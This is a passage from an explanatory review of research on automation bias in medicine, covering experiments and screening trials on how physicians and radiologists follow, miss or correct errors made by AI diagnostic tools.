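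The 105 physicians in the first experiment each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

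They gave the drug to 89% of the patients in the "highly sensitive" group and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the others.

The physicians' choices helped make the classification look right. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" group. A physician could have noticed the error by comparing only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. The error also did harm in the simulation, because each physician left about ten more patients untreated in the "less sensitive" group than in the other, and treating those ten would have added about five recoveries.

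In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of those it labeled "less sensitive". They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, though the correct rating for both was zero. Each physician had seen about 19 untreated patients in the "less sensitive" group, most of whom recovered. The AI's labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the ratings, but they may not explain why the physicians believed the drug worked. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group that saw patients without labels.

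These results come from an artificial task in which the physicians had no medical history to consult and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues point out that most doctors learn to work within established classifications and to challenge them only for strong reasons. This is usually sensible, since a few dozen patients are weak evidence against a properly tested system. But overseers are therefore unlikely to discover a system's errors from their own cases, and they may need someone to compile outcomes across many patients.

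### Whether wrong advice from a person does the same harm

Doctors also accept bad advice from colleagues, so deferring to a machine may not be a separate weakness. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared responses to AI and human advice among 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

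Wrong advice made both groups much less accurate. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. The supposed source of the advice made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice still made them less accurate.

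Doctors' stated opinions of an AI may therefore not predict well whether they will follow it. Vinas and colleagues similarly found in their first experiment that neither physicians' attitudes toward AI nor their ratings of the system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

On the two X-rays with wrong advice, 28% of radiologists were right both times and 28% were wrong both times. Among the other physicians, 17% were right both times and 42% were wrong both times. Radiologists therefore caught the wrong advice about 50% of the time, and the other physicians about 38%. Gaube and colleagues conclude that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, but two cases per person are too few to establish this. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being right on each case, about 25% would be right twice and 25% wrong twice, close to the 28% observed for each.

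The experiment suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to accept advice. It does not show that an AI's mistakes are as easy to catch as a colleague's, because people also wrote the mistakes attributed to the AI. A real AI can make errors that no colleague would, and those might be easier or harder to recognize. Gaube and colleagues also note that physicians typically ask a colleague after reviewing a case themselves, whereas an AI's answer may be on the screen from the start. Even if both kinds of advice sway doctors equally, an AI that comments on every case has many more chances to mislead them.

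### What experience protects against

More experienced clinicians generally resist wrong advice better, but they still follow it often. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones and were no more likely to override correct advice. They still chose the wrong category in over half of the cases where the AI was wrong. There were only five radiologists in this group, with more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

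Larger groups show a similar pattern. Radiologists caught more errors than other physicians when reading chest X-rays. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The tool's wrong answers misled people with clinical training much less than those without it, but still had some effect on them.

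This protection probably comes mainly from clinicians' ability to judge the case themselves. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues used an invented disease, so medical knowledge helped little, and the physicians behaved much like the anonymous internet users in an earlier version of the task. Confidence may also matter. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were less sure of their own ratings. If expertise protects clinicians only when they can judge the case themselves, it will help least when an AI relies on signals they cannot see.

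Within a profession, years of experience do not reliably identify good overseers. Gaube and colleagues found that none of the personal characteristics they measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted which radiologists or other physicians were misled. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced participants relied less on the program. But reliance includes following good advice, so this does not show that they were better at recognizing when the program was wrong.

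The clinicians most vulnerable to an AI's errors may also benefit most from it. In the PulmoFoundation trial, the AI raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points among pathologists with less than five years of specialist experience and by 4.4 points among their senior colleagues. A hospital that allowed only senior pathologists to use the AI would give up much of the improvement.

### What the experiments leave open about routine practice

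Sánchez classifies evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal, which suggests a hypothesis but does not establish the size of an effect. The mammography experiment counts as a signal mainly because its AI was simulated and had a high error rate. Clinicians may check a usually reliable product less carefully, so they could follow a larger share of its errors in practice than in the laboratory, even if the total harm is lower.

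Working conditions could also raise or lower the rate. Clinicians may take more care at work than in an online experiment, but they may also come to trust a program after months of seeing it be right almost every time. Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias could be a particular concern in screening because the work is repetitive and standardized. Radiologists in his experiment read faster as the session went on, which could reflect either practice or growing trust.

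Sánchez reports that in the MASAI screening trial, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screening rounds in the group whose mammograms were read with AI, compared with 1.76 in the group with ordinary double reading. Radiologists may sometimes have followed wrong AI scores, but not often enough to make the programme miss more of these cancers overall.

Directly estimating how often clinicians defer to wrong AI advice would take far more data than researchers have collected. The PulmoFoundation trial produced 34 diagnoses in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist, working alone, was right. At that rate, researchers would need about 15,000 diagnoses made both with and without the AI to observe 100 such cases.

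## How clinicians miss what the AI fails to flag

When software does not mark a tumour on a mammogram, the radiologist can miss it in two ways. They may never see it, because they search less thoroughly or stop sooner than they would have without the software. Or they may see it but dismiss it, because they take the missing mark as evidence that the woman is healthy. Telling radiologists to look harder would help only with the first problem.

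### An experiment with British screening readers

The largest measured effect comes from the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues. Ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases, first without AI and then with a commercial program. The program had missed the cancer in 14 cases, wrongly marked 14 healthy women, and was right about the other 32 women, 26 of whom had cancer.

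Of the 14 cancers the program missed, readers found a median of 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

The program improved the readers' results on the 14 healthy women it had wrongly marked. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from three women correctly cleared to five or six. An example in AuntMinnie suggests why wrong marks might help. The program put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. They may have taken a low score as a sign that the spot was probably harmless.

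With the program, the readers recalled fewer women of both kinds. The recall rate fell from 71% to 39% for women whose cancers the program missed and from 79% to 61% for healthy women it wrongly marked. Readers who had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session would show the same pattern. A second viewing alone seems unlikely to nearly halve the number of cancers that experienced readers find, but the fixed order may account for part of the fall.

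Hall (2026) concludes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that readers' scepticism about false marks is fairly well calibrated. That seems generous, since the readers still called back most of the healthy women with false marks.

### Whether readers looked less or judged differently

With the program on, the readers' gaze changed slightly when the program was wrong, but not measurably when it was right. On the cancers it missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without it. On the healthy women it wrongly marked, fixations averaged 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 without it. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false marks.)

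Taib and colleagues, whom Hall quotes, think readers overlooked the unmarked cancers because they put less effort into searching. Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye tracking "explained the mechanism".

The changes look too small to explain the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks. Over that time, the lower rate means less than one fewer fixation out of about twelve. If every fixation had the same independent chance of revealing the tumour, making 6% fewer fixations would lower sensitivity from 71% to about 69%. A fall to 39% would require about 60% fewer.

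The figures make it more likely that readers often looked at the tumour, as they had in the first session, but this time did not report it. This is not conclusive, because real searches are not random and an average can hide a change in one place. A reader who skipped only the part of the breast with the tumour would miss it while making almost as many fixations.

The Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues contains evidence for both kinds of failure. The average time for two radiologists to read an exam fell from 21 seconds without AI to 13 seconds with it, so these readers did stop sooner. But the flags they withdrew were mostly for ambiguous findings. The first readers withdrew 8% of their flags on exams where they had noted calcifications, and 29% where they had noted architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of the tissue. Most of the women in the second group were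 healthy, so withdrawing the flag was usually right. The cancers missed as a result tended to be small. With AI, the radiologists found 119 invasive tumours of up to 15 mm, down from 134 without it, and 128 larger tumours, also down from 134.

### Less searching with better results

Looking at less of the image does not necessarily make readers less accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 screening exams with and without a different commercial AI program. Half of the exams were from women with cancer.

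| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |

The changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be due to chance, but the others are unlikely to be. The radiologists spent about the same time on each exam but shifted their attention from the rest of the breast to the lesions. Their coverage of the breast fell by about a seventh, yet they became more accurate. The fall in coverage was proportionally larger than the change in the British readers' fixation rate, though the two measures differ.

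The display's design may have helped. The program first showed an overall category for the exam, and its marks appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button. In Hall (2025), *Mammography Study*, Gommers suggests that the radiologists searched as usual first and looked at the marked regions after clicking. They reached lesions no faster with AI, which supports this explanation. Even so, in *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers told RSNA that a low score probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through normal cases.

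The two experiments probably differ mainly in their cases. Taib and colleagues chose theirs so that the program missed 14 of 40 cancers, far more than a good program would miss in a typical set. Moving attention to the marked regions helps when the marks are right. If a program marks 90% of cancers, a gain of four percentage points on those outweighs a loss of 32 points on the other 10%. Average accuracy can therefore rise while readers get much worse at catching the cancers the program misses.

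Ridley's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* describes a 2012 experiment in which people searched less completely when software marked likely targets. They found more of the marked targets and fewer of the unmarked ones, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The participants were looking for a letter T among Ls, so the effect does not depend on anything specific to medicine.

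The software's effect on readers seems to depend on how it presents its findings. In a small chest X-ray experiment, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers took longer when the software's marks were on the screen, and their gaze did not shift in the way Gommers and colleagues had observed.

### Which readers the older software helped and harmed

Researchers had found the same problem with the first generation of computer-aided detection. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed. They assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and chose mostly cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Twenty readers using the software found so few of the cancers that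 the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same mammograms without it.

| What the software did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. The readers without the software recalled more cancers even among those the software had marked in the right place, so they may have been somewhat more skilled or more willing to recall patients. But that gap was 9 percentage points and could be due to chance, while the gap for completely unmarked cases was 25 points. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Without those six, the recall rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it.

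The readers had good reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. The software put about two marks on the average case, most of them on harmless spots, so a case with no marks stood out. All twenty readers had also used the software in an earlier trial, where at most about a quarter of the unmarked cases in any set were cancers, compared with a third in the new set.

The software missed two thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third in the earlier trial, and some of the readers did not notice the change. Only ten completed a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

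That earlier trial, in which 50 readers each read 180 cases with and without the software, found no average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the results for the 60 cancers to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out. They scored each reader's unaided skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software.

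With the software, the 44 lower-scoring readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six highest-scoring readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. The software had correctly marked most of the easier cancers but only about a quarter of the harder ones.

Without the software, the best readers found 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers, so there were more cancers that the software could lead them to miss. This complicates the finding that experienced radiologists are better at resisting wrong advice. They may be better at rejecting a wrong answer when the software displays one, but on an unmarked mammogram it displays none.

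The finding about the best readers is fragile, though. Six readers and 15 cancers make only about 90 pairs of readings, so the loss comes to about 13 missed cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues also set the cutoffs between groups after seeing where the effect appeared, which tends to exaggerate it. And people who top a ranking partly by luck usually do worse on another attempt, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence on their results, because a reader's skill score was only weakly related to how many cancers that reader found.

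### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without software, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established it. People searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

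Wolfe and Michael Van Wert attributed the effect to people giving up searching sooner when targets are rare and demanding more evidence before deciding that something is a target. Eye tracking supports the first change, because people searching for rare targets more often stop before they have looked at the target. Both changes make sense when almost every image is normal, but they lead people to miss more of the few targets that appear.

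Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this happens to radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing an added case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six.

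The radiologists knew that the second session was a test, so rarity was not the only thing that changed. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because people should take at least as much care with patients they believe are real. But the radiologists also had nothing else to do during the three-hour test, unlike on a working day.

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites contrasting work by David Gur and colleagues, in which changing the share of abnormal images hardly affected radiologists' AUC. This conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to, because readers who rank cases equally well and demand more evidence before recalling a patient will have the same AUC but miss more cancers.

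Kunar and colleagues also ran five experiments in which they trained people without medical expertise to find masses in mammograms. People missed fewer masses when simulated software marked them correctly, but they missed many when the marks were wrong or absent. In Kunar's 2022 experiments, where 10% of the images contained a cancer, people missed more cancers when there was no mark than when the only mark was in the wrong place. The readers that Alberdi and colleagues studied showed the same pattern. Some of the unmarked cancers in Alberdi's study were harder to see, but Kunar placed the cancers at random, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the pattern. A missing mark seems to do more harm than a misplaced one, perhaps because any mark gives people a reason to keep looking.

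### Why the catch rate may fall as AI improves

An overseer's rare target is the AI's mistake. Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer, and its software leaves 9,000 exams unmarked. If the software misses 30% of the cancers, 12 of the unmarked exams show cancer, or one in 750. If a better version misses only 5%, two do, or one in 4,500. If readers respond to this rarity as people do in search experiments, they will catch a smaller share of the better version's misses. They also have more reason to trust the better version when it leaves an exam unmarked, so even careful readers might dismiss more of the ambiguous spots they notice.

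Patients can still be better off. If readers confirm every cancer the software marks, the share of cancers that everyone misses is

*m*(1 − *c*),

where *m* is the share the software misses and *c* is the catch rate. With *m* at 30% and *c* at 50%, the service misses 15% of cancers. With *m* at 5%, it misses at most 5%, even if the readers catch nothing. The danger lies in small improvements. If *m* falls from 10% to 8% while *c* falls from 50% to 30%, the share of missed cancers rises from 5% to 5.6%.

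Researchers have tested parts of this argument separately. The prevalence effect is well established in the laboratory and has some support in the clinic, and several experiments have found that readers miss more cancers when software leaves them unmarked. The evidence on how the two combine is mixed. Kunar reports that in a search for letters, wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare. But Kunar and colleagues found no prevalence effect when people searched for a range of masses with the software's help.

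The claim that a better AI lowers the catch rate is therefore an inference. It assumes that readers adjust to the rate of unmarked cancers in particular, which may be wrong. The prevalence experiments made the targets themselves rarer, whereas a better AI makes only unmarked cancers rarer and leaves cancer as common as before. Readers may have little chance to learn the rate of unmarked cancers because, as Kunar and colleagues point out, a missed cancer may not come to light until the woman's next screening, up to three years later.

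If readers trust a program based more on its reputation than on its current performance, their catch rate may change little when the program improves, and they may not become more careful when it gets worse. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good program might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

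Taib and colleagues advise vendors to prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss some of the false marks. But they want vendors to do this without adding marks. Their readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, nine seconds longer than on cases with none. The simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to mark less suspicious findings too, which adds marks. It would also make unmarked exams less common and more likely to be cancer-free, so readers might trust them even more.

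## When a human check improves the final result

A screening service can find more cancers after introducing AI even though its readers catch fewer of the cancers that the AI misses. Suppose an AI finds 800 of 1,000 cancers:

| Readers | Found among the 800 the AI finds | Found among the 200 the AI misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 624 (78%) | 142 (71%) | 766 (76.6%) |
| With AI | 760 (95%) | 78 (39%) | 838 (83.8%) |

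Only the 71% and the 39% are measurements, from the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The other rates are hypothetical.

With the AI, the readers find 72 more cancers. But the number of cancers that both they and the AI miss rises from 58 to 122, or from a quarter to three quarters of all the cancers the service misses. A manager who looked only at the total would have no reason to suspect that the readers had become worse at correcting the AI.

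If the AI missed about 35% of cancers, readers would gain as much on the cancers it finds as they would lose on those it misses.

### The break-even point

Whether AI helps the readers is a different question from whether the readers improve on the AI. To answer the second question, we have to compare the reviewed results with the AI's answers left alone. Let *e* be the AI's error rate and, as before, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful-override rate. After the review, the error rate is

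*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

The review removes *ec* of the errors and adds (1 − *e*)*w* new ones. It therefore helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which rearranges to

*e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*).

A reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct answers improves the final result only if the AI's error rate is above the break-even point of 5.7%. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 50 errors and introduces 27, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.7%. If the AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, the same reviewer corrects 10 errors and introduces 29, so the error rate rises from 2% to 3.9%.

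This calculation assumes that *c* and *w* stay fixed as the AI improves, and that the reviewer replaces every error they catch with the right answer. In practice, reviewers may catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors, but they may also overrule it less often when it is right. Whether review improves the final result depends on the ratio between these two rates. The reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and more than 49 times as likely when it is wrong 2% of the time.

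Few clinicians in the experiments came close to that. In the mammography experiment with planted errors, the very experienced radiologists were 2.6 times as likely to reject a wrong rating as a right one. The AI was wrong 30% of the time, so they needed a ratio of 2.3 to improve on it, and they did slightly better than the AI alone. In the PulmoFoundation trial, the AI was wrong on only 2.3% of cases, so the pathologists needed a ratio of about 43. They corrected 22% of its errors but overrode about 7% of its correct answers, a ratio of roughly three. They were right on 92% of cases with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right on 98%.

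One argument for keeping a reviewer anyway is that the AI might suddenly get worse, for instance after a faulty update. Suppose its error rate is normally 2% but jumps to 20% when it malfunctions. The reviewer in the example would cut the 20% to 12.4%, but would add almost two percentage points of error the rest of the time. Review would therefore improve average accuracy only if the AI were malfunctioning more than a fifth of the time. The case for a reviewer is much stronger if they can recognize the malfunction and have the system switched off, because every later patient then benefits too.

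The formula also counts all errors equally, which clinicians would not do. In the Swedish reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the radiologists using AI missed a net 23 more cancers and wrongly recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Their accuracy rose, but the result is worse if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

### Results from screening programmes

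The first generation of computer-aided detection for mammography was a disappointment. Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that American centres became less accurate after adopting it, largely because they recalled more healthy women. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study by Constance Lehman and colleagues, which covered 271 radiologists at 66 centres and more than 300,000 patients. The software did not improve the radiologists' performance, and those who read both with and without it detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it. American centres were using such software for more than 70% of screening exams.

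Computer-aided detection has done better in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reviews two randomized trials that measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. The rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one with 1,058. In the smaller trial, the gain came mainly from adenomas less than 10 mm across. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer. A doctor can check a mark during a colonoscopy by looking more closely at the spot, which may partly explain why the marks helped.

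The best evidence on modern AI in mammography comes from the completed MASAI trial of 105,934 women. Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. The rate of interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the results make an increase of more than 18% with AI unlikely. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez.

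Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers barely fall. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

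The MASAI trial shows that AI with fewer human readings can screen mammograms at least as well as two radiologists. But no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show how much the remaining human readings contributed.

The German PRAIM study gives some idea of that contribution. It compared 260,739 women for whom at least one of two radiologists used AI with 201,079 for whom neither did (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged unsuspicious exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. It also rated the control group's exams, but the radiologists did not see those ratings.

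| Exams the software rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference, per 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

Radiologists in the AI group caught 20 cancers that the software had cleared, or about one per 7,700 exams. They would have found 36 at the control group's rate. They may have deferred to the software, but they discussed about as many of these exams as the control group did and recalled slightly more of the women, which would be surprising if they had stopped checking. The gap could also be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total.

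The radiologists' choices also make the groups hard to compare. They decided exam by exam whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it to read the exams tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. In 59% of the AI group's exams, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so a colleague who had not seen the tag may have caught some of the 20 cancers. We also can't calculate a catch rate from these figures, because Eisemann and colleagues had not yet followed the women for long enough to know how many cancers the software and the radiologists both missed.

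While finding the 20 cancers in exams tagged normal, radiologists also recalled 1,885 women without cancer, or 94 for each cancer found. In the AI group as a whole, they recalled about six women without cancer for each cancer found. At the average of 39 seconds per exam, reading all 154,891 exams tagged normal once would take about 1,700 hours, and the German programme requires two readings.

The software also checked the radiologists. If a radiologist judged an exam normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. This happened for 2,233 exams, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them. The changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses that, according to Eisemann and colleagues, the programme would otherwise have missed. Nobody yet knows how many of the alerts that radiologists rejected were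 also correct.

After adjusting for the radiologists' choices, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. The detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group instead of 2.5% lower. Reading the exams tagged normal therefore added very little to cancer detection but accounted for a substantial share of the recalls.

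Another research group has since tried leaving such exams unread. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study from March 2026 in which radiologists did not read the two thirds of exams that the AI rated low-risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, but so did the recall rate, unlike in the German calculation. Since nobody could recall a woman from an unread exam, the extra recalls must have come from the third that radiologists still read. The programme found more cancers than before even though the human catch rate on the low-risk exams was zero.

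### How clinicians weigh AI advice

Clinicians can do better than both the AI and their own unaided judgement only if they give each the right weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of various findings with and without an AI's estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgement of five specialists.

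The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Ideally combining its estimates with the radiologists' would have raised the AUC to 0.88. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' judgement. Their answers did improve when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not use.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of one to four:

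log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. An ideal reasoner who measured that strength correctly would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and their own (*d* = 1). Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, a pattern the researchers call automation neglect.

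The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, and the AI's estimate would multiply the odds by four if it were independent. If it is independent, the right answer is 50%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would say about 30%. If the AI only reacted to a shadow that the radiologist had already considered, its estimate adds nothing, so the right answer is still 20% and the radiologist's answer is too high.

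Underweighting alone would make the AI less useful but not harmful, because the radiologists would still move in the right direction. Treating the evidence as independent can move them in the wrong direction. According to the model, the AI should clearly have helped in about a quarter of assessments. In those, it brought radiologists an average of 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' judgement, but in the rest it moved them three to four points further away. The AI helped most when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was uncertain.

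People can give advice too little weight on average and still give it too much when it is wrong, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice too readily. The form of the advice may matter too, since people can adjust their own estimate slightly in response to a probability but tend to accept or reject a category outright. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs with AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

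Radiologists may weigh advice differently as they gain experience with a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines the use of AI in ordinary practice to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists' disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. This could mean that they learned when to trust the AI or that they became less critical. The rate of disagreement alone can't distinguish between these explanations without a check of whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

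Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how the radiologists in their experiment behaved, the best arrangement would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's estimates. For one common finding, radiologists would take part in at most about half of the cases, mostly without AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would show them the AI's estimates far more often.

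This arrangement maximizes average performance, but it removes human oversight from the cases in which the AI is confident. If the AI started making confident mistakes, no radiologist would review those cases. The calculation also assumes that the five specialists were right, so a radiologist who noticed something real that they had missed would have counted as mistaken.

### Which clinicians benefit

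AI assistance can affect people very differently even when its average effect is near zero. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the radiologists from the same experiment across 15 kinds of findings. Error was the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI, average error fell by 1.4 points for the radiologist who benefited most and rose by 1.3 for the one who fared worst. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points.

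Radiologists' years of experience, specialization in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and skill without AI did not predict who would benefit from AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on separate cases, the relationship between the two was not statistically significant. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain more when the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, but chance alone can produce that pattern.

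*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) qualifies this using data from all 227 radiologists. It considers both accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their actual accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI than others with similar calibration, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. The calibration result makes sense, because people who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to accept advice. But a hospital can't tell from a CV how well calibrated a radiologist is, so it would have to test its radiologists.

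The size of the AI's own error mattered more clearly:

| Distance between the AI's probability and the specialists' | Average change in the radiologist's error with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points smaller |
| 20 to 40 points | 1.5 points larger |
| 40 to 60 points | 3.6 points larger |
| 60 to 80 points | 6.6 points larger |
| Over 80 points | 16.8 points larger |

The table includes only 371 assessments with errors of more than 80 points, compared with 176,130 in the top row. These errors had the largest effect on the radiologists. If radiologists reliably recognized gross errors, the effect should have been small. Yu and colleagues caution that the AI's error varies along with other things, such as how likely the finding is, so we can't tell from the table how the radiologists were reasoning.

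AI estimates that were too high did more harm than estimates that were too low by the same amount, and moderately low estimates improved the radiologists' answers. Perhaps the radiologists tended to set their own probabilities too high, so a low estimate moved them closer to the right answer. The AI's underestimates did not do the damage here that missing marks did in mammography.

### Whether teams outperform the better partner

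*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, from medicine and many other fields, that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

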